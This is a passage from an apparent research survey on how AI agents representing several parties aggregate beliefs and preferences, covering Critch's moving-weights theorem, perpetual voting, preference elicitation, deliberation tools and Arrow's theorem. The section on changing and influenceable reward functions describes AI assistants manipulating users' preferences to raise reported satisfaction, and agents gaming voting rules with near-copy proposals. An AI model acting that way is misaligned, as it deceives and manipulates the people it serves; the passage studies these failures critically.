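The weights can change quickly. Suppose they start equal, and the machine makes three observations that one party predicted with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The first party's weight is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729 and the other's by 0.1³ = 0.001, a ratio of 729 to 1. After that, the machine will make the first party worse off only if the other gains more than 729 times what the first loses. If the parties always give the same probabilities, the ratio never changes, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

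Critch's main example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. An even split is worth 20 to each. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice values this policy at 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also values it at 27, so both prefer it to the even split.

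A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). The robot therefore gives Alice everything if *r* is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if it is below 1/3, and splits the cake in between, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it to Bob score the same, so the robot could choose between them by colour. But Alice would still get at most 20, and the same goes for Bob at 2/3, so every fixed weight leaves at least one of them with less than 27.

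Moving weights produce this policy. Suppose both weights start at one half. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, against 20 for a split. If the cake looks green, giving Bob the whole cake wins by the same margin. The robot follows this policy whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11, so either of them could concede a good deal of weight in the bargaining without changing what the robot does.

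The proof begins with the set of expected utilities the parties can reach, which is convex because they could toss a coin between two policies before the machine starts, as in Nash's bargaining problem. Any Pareto optimal policy must therefore maximise some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. This sum equals the expected utility in an imaginary world that depends on a weighted coin the machine cannot see. With probability *w*₁, the world works as party 1 believes and party 1's utility is the one to maximise. With probability *w*₂, the same is true of party 2. The best policy for the joint machine is thus the best policy for a single agent who doesn't know how the coin landed. Such an agent would use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each side according to how well the corresponding party's beliefs predicted the latest observation,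 and these probabilities are the moving weights.

The coin is only a device, and Alice's knowledge of cake colours doesn't give her a better moral claim to cake. Critch acknowledges that many people would think it a mistake to link facts and values this way. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. Even a policy that serves only party 1 is Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the weights and compare the result with their disagreement points.

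### Agreement for opposite reasons

Both 27s are expectations, and they can't both be accurate. If red and green are equally likely, Alice and Bob each get the whole cake half the time and average 15, which is 5 less than from an even split. If the true probability of red is *p*, Alice averages 30*p* and Bob 30(1 − *p*). She does better than with an even split only if *p* is above 2/3, and he does only if *p* is below 1/3, so they can't both gain. The bet also reduces the cake's total value from 40, when each gets half, to 30, when one person gets it all. Alice and Bob accept this loss because each expects the other to bear it.

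In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls unanimity *spurious* when people agree on what to do but disagree on the reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some hope that foreign goods and people will end the old way of life. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. One group will be disappointed. Mongin argues that an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should not treat this unanimity as a reason for or against it.

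*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6. Both prefer to fight, so both put their chances above 5/6, and they can't both be right. The paper proposes that a group should have to follow its members' unanimous preferences only between options whose probabilities they all agree on. From this requirement, it derives that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its belief is a weighted average of their beliefs. A robot that followed this approach with equal weights would put the chance of a red cake at 50%, value the bet at 15 for each person and split the cake.

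*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a less restrictive test. A deal passes if everyone prefers it and there is at least one belief under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails because no value of *p* makes both people better off. But suppose an inventor thinks her company has a 90% chance of success, and an investor who thinks it has a 30% chance offers to fund it for half the profit. This deal passes because, at either probability, he would expect a gain and she would be glad to avoid the risk. The test requires knowing the parties' utilities but not their actual beliefs, which would make it fairly practical for software that checks deals between agents.

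There is still a case for allowing the bet. Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, and both would consider the policy without the bet worse. Critch also has the practical concern that countries that don't like the terms of a shared AI system may build rival systems instead, with less time to make them safe. These arguments are strongest when the parties chose the arrangement themselves and can withstand a loss. They are much weaker for people on a street who never agreed to the city's system, or whose agents accepted a bet without their knowledge.

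### Sharing evidence and limiting the shift

Comparing evidence before bargaining may remove the disagreement. The cake bet appeals to Alice and Bob only while each is more than two-thirds sure of being right. If they talk, and Alice's probability for red and Bob's for green both drop to 60%, the bet is worth 18 to each and both would rather split the cake.

Another of Mongin's examples shows how agreement can mislead without this step. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball will answer "odd", since the other person probably drew a black one. But if both answer "odd", both must have drawn white, so the total is two and both answers are wrong, though each was reasonable. They can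 correct themselves once they hear each other's answers. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar problem for the 2004 proposal to respect unanimity only where probabilities match. Even this rule can commit a group to a choice that all its members would reject if they pooled what they knew.

Critch's theorem applies once the parties have finished comparing evidence. Getting them to do this is one of the paper's open problems, because a party with valuable information may demand more weight in exchange for sharing it.

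Parties can also lie about their beliefs. The cake example shows that rewarding good predictions doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, although a reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published a later paper on this approach, suggested it would. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red but tells the robot 50%, while Bob reports honestly and the weights start equal. If the cake looks red, the weights become 5 to 1 in her favour and she still gets all of it. If it looks green, they become 5 to 9, which is close enough for the robot to split the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her real beliefs, lying raises Alice's expected payoff from 27 to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects only 18, less than from an even split.

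A simpler safeguard is to set a minimum weight for each party. With a minimum of 10%, the ratio of 729 to 1 would stop at 9 to 1, and the worse forecaster's larger interests would still count. Preventing the cake bet would require a minimum above one third, because the robot splits the cake only when neither weight exceeds 2/3. Without the bet, Alice and Bob would each expect 7 fewer points, given their initial beliefs. But another NIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality here, since they often prefer a fair deal to a more efficient one that favours the other side.

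A minimum also limits a side effect of Critch's rule, which is that the accuracy of a party's predictions changes its influence over every later decision, including decisions unrelated to those predictions. If the residents of a street misjudge how many vans will come in the morning, they also lose influence over noise at night, although they know best how much it bothers them. A delivery company with analysts and years of records will presumably predict traffic better than a residents' association, so the rule could steadily move influence to parties that already have more resources.

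### What the follow-ups added

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the theory for any number of parties, without experiments. It points out that the parties can bet on facts that have no bearing on anything they care about. If two people bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, the year starts to matter to whoever holds the money. Similarly, contracts between parties with different beliefs will tend to contain hidden bets. Making those bets explicit could make the contracts more attractive, provided the loser is still willing to honour them.

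Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) presented the first working version in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. An agent moves around a small grid that represents a frozen lake. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move fails with probability 0.2. In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but each successful move multiplied the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successful moves, the ratio was about six times its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1.

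In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first party had given that failure a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and no later observation could raise it. The agent went to goal 2. A party that is too sure of its predictions can lose all its influence after a single surprise, which is another reason to set a minimum weight.

Desai and colleagues also examined when a losing party would notice that it was losing. At each step they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times using the losing party's beliefs. In the first run, the party that wanted goal 2 would have rated its prospects highly until the agent turned, and then much lower, which would give it a reason to abandon the arrangement. A policy that both parties welcomed at the start may therefore need some way to hold them to it later.

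In this small experiment, the agent could always see its own position, and the researchers supplied both parties' beliefs as exact probabilities, which real people would struggle to state. The experiment confirms that software can follow the rule, but it involved no people who would be affected by the result.

### Weights that follow past losses

Critch's rule ignores how often a party has lost. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, starts from that problem. Five friends have dinner together every week, and three prefer French food while two prefer Indian. A majority vote picks French food every time, although most people would think it fairer to choose Indian food two weeks in five. A *perpetual voting* rule uses past results to help decide the next vote. The options and topics can change between rounds, and nobody needs to know in advance what will come up.

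Lackner compares eight voting rules. One is ordinary approval voting, in which people mark every option they approve of and the option with the most marks wins. Under another, Perpetual Consensus, every voter starts with a weight of 1. The option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins, not counting supporters whose weight is zero or less. Every voter's weight then rises by 1, and the supporters who counted towards the win share a deduction equal to the number of voters. Suppose Ann and Ben always want option A, and Cara always wants option B.

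| Round | Weights of Ann, Ben, Cara | Support for A | Support for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | A |

After the first round, Ann and Ben each gain 1 in weight and lose 1.5, half of the 3 deducted from the winning side. Cara gains 1 and loses nothing, so she wins the second round and then loses the full 3. By round 4 the weights are back where they started and the pattern A, B, A repeats, so Cara, who is a third of the group, wins a third of the votes.

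Perpetual Equality, another way to help past losers, puts the voters with the fewest wins first, so A and B would instead alternate. Cara would win as often as Ann and Ben, and so would have as much influence as the two of them together. A rule can also weight each voter only by how often that voter has lost, but *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) cites a proof by Lackner and Maly that no such rule always gives groups their proportional share, even when nobody's preferences change.

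Lackner tests the rules for this kind of proportionality and for two other properties. The first is that unanimous votes should not affect later results. Under Perpetual Reset, every winner's weight goes back to 1, so a majority could wipe out a minority's accumulated weight by adding a motion that nobody opposes. The second is a limit on how many rounds in a row a voter can lose. Lackner reports that only Perpetual Consensus passes all three tests. Its guarantee against long losing streaks is weak, though, because the limit Lackner proves is (*n*² + 3*n*)/4 rounds for *n* voters, or 115 for a group of 20. A follow-up, *Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens* (2021), acknowledges that the rule is also hard to explain to voters.

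Absent voters also cause problems if the rule treats them as approving of nothing, because their weight then rises by 1 every round and never falls. If Cara missed five rounds, she would return with a weight of 6 and win the next two votes alone, even if she would have been happy with the earlier results. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) tests giving each absent voter a software delegate that learns from the person's past votes. The simulation had 20 voters, a majority of 14 and a minority of 6, over 50 rounds. Absences made losing streaks longer under Perpetual Consensus and made influence less equal. With delegates, both measures stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half of the rounds, when the delegates had too few votes to learn from. Real people would probably be harder to represent,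 because the simulated voters chose by the same kind of formula that the delegates used to predict them.

Perpetual voting can also miss deals that help everyone. In the street example, Perpetual Consensus still rejects all three proposals when the groups vote on them separately. Every group has won two votes out of three, so nobody has a complaint by the rule's standard, even though passing all three proposals would have left every group better off. The rule therefore works best for decisions of similar importance that the parties can't combine into a package.

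Critch's rule gives parties the best deal, judged by their own beliefs when they sign it. It suits partners who enter freely, understand the bets they are making and can bear the losses. Perpetual voting is meant to give each group its share of decisions over the years, so that minorities have a reason to keep taking part. This makes it suitable for a club, a university department or a neighbourhood, where people have to keep dealing with each other.

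A public system could also treat facts and interests separately. It could rely more on forecasts from parties that have predicted well, use those forecasts to assess what is good for everyone, and decide whose wishes get priority next time based on past losses. If the cyclists were bad at predicting traffic, the system would stop using their traffic forecasts but give their safety as much weight as before. This would rule out bets that all the parties might have wanted, but on a shared street that is probably a small loss.

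## What happens when preferences are unclear or change during the negotiation?

The rules for shifting weights assume that each party's preferences are already known. An agent usually knows its principal's preferences only in part, and they can change while it bargains. It can ask its principal, but every question takes time and patience from the principal.

### When is another question worth asking?

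Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, weigh the cost of a question against the better deal that the answer might bring. In their example, an agent is buying software for Alice and the talks are almost over. Going without the software is worth 0.2 to her, and each question takes 0.2 off the value of the final result. The agent may not propose or accept a deal until it has asked Alice what that deal is worth, so it can never commit her to something worse than no deal. It has three deals to consider:

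- a risky deal, already on offer, worth anything from 0 to 1
- a safe deal, also on offer, worth between 0.4 and 0.6
- an attractive deal, worth between 0.8 and 0.9, that the supplier has only a 50% chance of accepting

The agent gives each deal a score. To score the risky deal, suppose Alice is already guaranteed a result worth *z*. Asking her about the deal would help only if her answer was above *z*. Counting lower answers as zero improvement, the average improvement is (1 − *z*)²/2. This equals the 0.2 penalty for asking when *z* is about 0.37, which is the risky deal's score. The safe deal scores 0.30. The attractive deal scores 0.325, because a refusal would leave Alice with 0.2, which lowers the average value of proposing it to about 0.525.

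The agent asks about the deal with the highest score and stops when the best deal it knows about is worth more than every remaining score. Here it starts with the risky deal. If Alice values that deal above 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise it asks about the attractive deal and proposes it. The risky and safe deals have the same average value, but a very good answer about the risky one would end the search. This plan gives Alice about 0.35 on average after a deduction for the questions. Asking about all three deals would leave her with about 0.05, which is worse than walking away.

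The rule comes from Martin Weitzman's 1979 solution to the problem of which closed boxes to open when opening each one costs money. Baarslag and Gerding tested it in 200 simulated scenarios, and it did better than asking at random, asking about everything or asking about the deals with the highest expected value. But they drew each simulated user's utilities from the same distributions the agent assumed, so the test doesn't show how the rule performs when the agent's starting beliefs are wrong.

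A question can also narrow down a value without settling it. *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) gives the example of an agent that sells energy to a neighbour on Alice's behalf. The agent can offer battery capacity now, worth 0.7 to Alice, or energy in 15 minutes, worth between 0.5 and 1. It can make both offers in turn and has to decide which to make first. Without more information, it would start with the energy in 15 minutes, which is worth 0.75 on average.

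The agent could ask Alice whether the later delivery is worth more than 0.75. If she says yes, its plan stays the same. If she says no, the later delivery's average value drops to 0.625 and the agent should offer the battery first. This gains 0.075 only if the neighbour would have accepted either offer. With an 80% chance of acceptance for each, that happens 64% of the time, and Alice says no half the time. The question is worth 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.075 = 0.024, so the agent should ask it only if the downside of asking is smaller than that. If the battery offer were worth 0.6, the question would be worth nothing, because neither answer would change the order of the offers.

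An agent that simply tries to learn as much as possible about its principal will waste questions in this way. In simulations of three standard negotiation problems, Baarslag and Kaisers's agent did better than agents that chose the questions with the least predictable answers. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as each question cost less than 6% of the highest possible utility. Their agent looks only one question ahead, because planning a whole series takes too much computation. The problem has since become a standard test. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, agents in the 2020 round of the annual contest for negotiating programs started with a partial ranking of the outcomes and incurred a cost for any further information.

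These methods require honest answers and a known measure of how much each question bothers the user, both of which are hard to get outside a simulation. Baarslag and colleagues group the obstacles to real use into three: learning what the principal wants and how the matter under negotiation works, serving the principal over a long period, and earning their trust. Learning what someone wants is difficult partly because people care about more than the terms of a deal, including whether they lost face, whether the other side listened and whether the relationship will last. An accurate model of something like a household's energy use may also be too complicated for the household to check. One suggestion is to keep a detailed model for the agent and a simpler one for the user, although the user would then be approving a simplification.

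Over a longer period, agents can trade favours, but promising a future favour is risky when nobody knows what they will need by then. Agents could use a virtual currency to keep count, but someone would have to decide how much each party starts with and what happens when one runs out. To earn trust, an agent should explain the possible consequences in plain terms, including the worst case, even if the other side cannot predict its tactics. It should also hand control back to a person when a deal goes beyond its mandate.

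### Decisions that change what people want

Asking stakeholders better questions is enough only if their answers remain accurate. A decision can change what people want. For example, neighbours who opposed closing a street to cars may come to like it once it is closed. Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, give the example of MoveOn, an online advocacy group that had more than five million members. When MoveOn campaigns for a cause, its members' opinions usually change, which affects the cause it should choose next.

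Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions. At each step, the system picks an option based on everyone's current rankings. Each person's ranking may then change, with probabilities that depend on the option picked. The designer gives each pick a reward based on the rankings at the time, and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per round, like delayed shares in Rubinstein's model. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A policy assigns a choice to every possible set of rankings, so it is a social choice rule and can be tested against the usual conditions for fair voting.

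Suppose three neighbours decide each month whether to close their street to cars on Sundays. One wants the closures and two don't. In any month with closures, each remaining opponent has a 50% chance of permanently switching to support them, while nobody changes their mind if the street stays open. The designer wants consensus, so a month scores 1 if all three neighbours prefer the chosen option and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Keeping the street open always scores 0 because the neighbour who wants closures objects. Closing it every month scores 0 until both opponents have switched, which takes just under three months on average, and the expected discounted total is about 7.7 out of a possible 10.

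The best policy by this measure overrules a two-to-one majority. It violates Condorcet consistency, which requires an option to win if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Parkes and Procaccia warn that this can happen and show how to compute the best policy among those that satisfy such a condition. In this example, that policy keeps the street open forever and earns 0. The designer's choice of reward and conditions therefore determines whether the system follows the majority or overrules it on the chance that opposition will fade.

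The computation is manageable if many people respond to decisions in the same way. Twenty people and two options give about a million possible sets of rankings, but if all twenty respond alike, the system needs only the number who prefer each option, which leaves 21 cases. Finding the probabilities of change is harder, and Parkes and Procaccia take them as given. The closures look worthwhile because of the 50% figure, which nobody would know for a real street. In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) extend the model by working out which rewards match the utilitarian rule. They also discuss cases where voting conditions lead to poor long-run results.

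### What discussion changes

*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) provides some evidence about how real preferences shift. It draws on work with 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, older people, LGBTQIA2+ people and immigrants. Twenty-eight gave interviews. Twelve residents rated pictures of 20 streets from 1 to 4 for accessibility, inclusivity, aesthetics and practicality, first alone and then in three discussion groups. Seventeen people ranked seven of the pictures on each of twelve criteria.

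Discussion cleared up factual misunderstandings, such as whether a street had ramps, and hearing about other people's experiences resolved some other differences. Disagreements rooted in identity or culture remained. LGBTQIA2+ participants often liked lively streets with flags and safe-space signs, while older participants tended to rate the same streets lower because of noise and crowding. Rankings also revealed conflicts that didn't show up on the four-point scale. Only twelve people took part in the discussions, and each demographic group that the researchers compared had two people, so these results suggest a pattern but can't show how common it is.

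Mushkani and colleagues propose *negotiative alignment*, in which an AI system records such disagreements and adjusts each group's weight as they arise. A small prototype scores how inclusive one street is. Six groups had rated the street 3, 2, 2, 2, 1.7 and 1.7, an average of 2.07. The published weights fit a rule that, in each round, moves a group's weight halfway towards its share of the total disagreement with the current score. The LGBTQIA2+ group, which gave the 3, disagrees most, so its weight doubles from 17% to 33%. This raises the score to 2.22, slightly closer to the 2.6 that participants gave the street collectively.

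This rule protects unusual views, but it also rewards exaggeration. If one of the groups that gave 1.7 claimed 1 instead, its weight after the first round would be 28% instead of 18%. The score would fall by 0.24, about twice as much as it would under a plain average. The prototype also measures how close each group stays to its original preferences and treats closeness as a sign that the group has kept its identity. But someone who learns that a street has a ramp should change their rating, and this measure would count that correction as a loss of identity.

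The Habermas Machine, a larger project on discussion, is a mediator built from language models that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts statements, for example 32, that try to express the group's common ground. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best ones. The participants then rank these, criticise the winner, and rank revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes, and participants never talk to each other directly.

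The researchers trained the system with 2,110 people in the UK. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. The main findings also held in a sample chosen to represent the UK population.

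Less division may mean that people learned from each other, or that a well-written compromise made their objections seem less important. The researchers found no relationship between bias in the statements and how people's beliefs changed, which is some evidence against steering. But even an unbiased statement can pressure people to agree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's (2025) objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Volpe points out that Habermas himself did not argue that deliberation should aim at consensus.

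In later work on much larger groups, Tessler and colleagues expect that maximising approval among thousands of people could produce short, bland statements, and that it would be difficult to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results ten at a time. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But if 100 residents share an unusual view and one sits at each table, their view could disappear in the first round. Language models may also predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so another proposal is to show people their predicted rankings and let them make corrections. People would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so Low and colleagues let agents deliberate on people's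 behalf on Habermolt.

### Winning agreement by changing people

A system rewarded when people agree can earn that reward by writing better proposals or by making people easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) explains how ordinary training can encourage systems to make people easier to satisfy. In one of its examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, which rises more when the assistant soothes her worries about her health than when it reminds her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her worries, and Alice ends up content in a way that would have horrified her earlier self.

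Their model resembles the one by Parkes and Procaccia, but it follows one person, whose evaluation of the same event can change. Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He currently rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them would have a total of +100 after showing him three. In a negotiation, an agent rewarded for closing deals could similarly tell the residents every week that quiet nights are unrealistic, until they accept terms they would once have refused.

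Limiting how far ahead the system plans helps only with some kinds of influence. A system that plans one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because it doesn't count the later gains. But it will still choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click even though it later loses the user's trust. Planning further ahead lets the system account for that loss, but it makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues use small mathematical examples, so their results show what a training goal rewards, not how often real systems behave this way.

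### Which changes are legitimate?

To avoid such results, a designer has to decide which version of a person should judge what the system does. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a problem with each.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays off |
| Final | The person at the end | Everything the person wanted earlier stops counting |
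| Initial | The person at the start | Early wishes become permanent, even if the person would have outgrown them |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often, the only permitted action is to do nothing |
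| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Clickbait works in one step, and the system becomes less capable |
| Privileged | A version chosen as correct, such as a better-informed self | Someone has to choose that version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, each of which must find the system at least as good as its absence | One version can block almost anything |

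Relying on a person's initial wishes can make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Unambiguous desirability works like a negotiation among a person's possible selves, where the disagreement point is life without the system and every self has a veto. Suppose a resident rates car-free Sundays at −2 before trying them and +3 afterwards. The earlier self would veto the trial, even though the resident would later be glad of it. But the same ratings could describe a resident who gave in after months of pressure, so a standard based only on ratings can't distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, noting that a different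 story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. They remain fairly optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without having settled these questions.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject unambiguous desirability because it would probably recommend inaction too often. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and try to set limits on it. A system would aim to improve a person's wellbeing within five constraints, and each has a weakness:

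- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Alice's assistant could satisfy this by weakening her concern for her health, which removes the conflict as effectively as changing her diet.
- *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person doesn't reject the result when looking back. Alice doesn't, but the assistant helped to form the opinion she now looks back with.
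- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast preferences move compared with a baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The choice of baseline can decide the result. The proposed formula also compares average preferences, so a system equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions could pass.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids making people's factual errors worse. But a system can mislead with a selection of true facts, and someone has to judge what counts as an error.
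- *Empowerment* tells the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. Negotiated agreements close options by design, and keeping them open for one party can leave the others unable to plan.

The constraints are stronger together than any of them is alone. For example, calming Alice with false reassurance would pass the coherence test but break epistemic integrity. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they haven't set the baseline or the limits, and that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Their paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments, so it's still unclear whether a system could measure any of this reliably.

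### When to reopen an agreement

An agent can decide whether to recheck an old answer with the same test it uses for new questions. Suppose the deal over the street has five years left, its utilities are measured per year, and there is a 20% chance that the value of calmer nights to the residents has fallen from 7 to 1. If it has, the full package leaves them 1 point a year worse off than no deal. A new survey would be worth up to 0.2 × 1 × 5 = 1 point to them, provided they could leave the deal if the survey confirmed the change.

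If they left, the whole package could collapse, because with the new figure no combination of the three proposals leaves every group at least as well off as before the deal. The shopkeepers would then lose 5 points a year and the cyclists 1. A right to reopen the deal at any time would also let a group claim to have changed its mind whenever it wanted better terms. Fixed review dates reduce both problems, because shopkeepers can plan their deliveries around them and nobody can threaten to leave between reviews.

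The Montreal results suggest an exception for factual errors. There is a good case for correcting an error in the original survey immediately, but a change in what the residents want can usually wait for the next review unless the agreement is causing serious harm.

Who bears the consequences partly determines whose later view should count. Alice's diet mainly affects Alice, so her current wishes should normally prevail in the end. But she asked for help in resisting them, and an assistant that obeyed her first request for fast food would not be giving her that help. She could choose a waiting period in advance, such as a day for one meal and a month for cancelling the whole instruction. When a deal affects a street, the people who live there at the time of a review should have a say even if they never agreed to the original deal. Others who spent money because of that deal may still deserve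 compensation.

It is harder to tell whether a person has changed their mind or has just been worn down. Low and colleagues propose asking people who edit an opinion whether the agent got it wrong or they changed their mind. Here, people should also be able to answer, "I still want it, but I'm tired of arguing." The record of the negotiation can also help. A change is more convincing if it follows new information or a trial than if it follows the tenth repetition of the same request. It is also more convincing if it lasts after a few weeks without messages from the agent, or if the person repeats it to someone with no stake in the deal. A system with many users could stop messaging a random group for a while, then compare changes in their preferences with changes in other users' preferences.

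An agent that is rewarded more when its principal reports being satisfied has a reason to change the principal's preferences instead of improving the deal. Scoring the deal only by the preferences recorded at the start would remove much of that incentive, but it would also penalise an agent whose principal had learned something. A compromise is to score the deal by both the original and the later preferences. If the deal beats the disagreement point on both, it can go ahead. If it does so only on the later preferences, as with the resident who went from −2 to +3, someone independent of the agent should speak to the principal before the deal becomes final.

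## Can negotiation avoid the impossibility results of voting theory?

Even if every agent knows exactly what its principal wants and nobody's wishes change, the agents still have to turn conflicting preferences into one decision. Voting theory contains several proofs that no method of doing this has every property people would like. Some researchers hope that agents can get around these results by negotiating. Bargaining can avoid the best-known one, Arrow's theorem, though not because the agents talk to each other. It can't avoid the results about lying.

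### Arrow's theorem and the voting cycle

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group. He wanted such a rule to meet five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The group's ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
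- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B (unanimity).
- Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how each person ranks those two, not on anyone's opinion of a third option (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails on consistency. Suppose a street has one spare strip of kerb, which could become a loading bay (A), a cycle lane (B) or a row of trees (C). The shopkeepers' agent ranks A over B over C, the cyclists' agent ranks B over C over A, and the residents' agent ranks C over A over B. Two of the three agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences are circular.

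The order of proposals then decides the winner. If the agents first choose between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, the final winner is A, and if they start with C and A, it is B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. The same happens in a negotiation where a mediator suggests one change at a time and adopts whatever a majority accepts.

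Other rules can break a cycle, but in different ways. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The paper compares the first three rules in the table below. The last two rows apply two more rules to the same ballots.

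| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | An option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option | C |
| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its voters' next choices count instead | A |
| Ranked Pairs | The narrowest majority in the cycle is ignored | B |
| Kemeny | The group adopts the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences | B |
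| Copeland | An option gets a point for each rival that it beats by a majority | Three-way tie |

The Borda count also violates independence. It ranks C first, B second and A last, but if A drops out, B beats C by 13 votes to 10. The order of B and C therefore depends on whether A is an option, even though A comes last.

Forster and colleagues plan to compare Borda, Copeland, Ranked Pairs and versions of Kemeny in their travel recommender, and to measure each stakeholder's influence on the final list. Their paper describes the design but has no results. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of voting rule matters. In its experiments, agents with different teaching roles vote on how to respond to a student. With the same roles and tasks, changing the voting rule changed which roles tended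 to win. The winner also changed in 56% to 70% of cases when the agents could criticise and revise their proposals.

Agents that write their own proposals can also exploit a voting rule by adding near-copies of an option they favor. Suppose three agents prefer a loading bay to a cycle lane and two prefer the lane. The two add a slightly worse version of the lane, which everyone ranks just below the original. The bay now scores 6 under Borda and the original lane scores 7, so the minority wins. Conitzer and colleagues consider this problem especially relevant to chatbots, whose possible answers are often nearly identical. This trick doesn't work under the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses.

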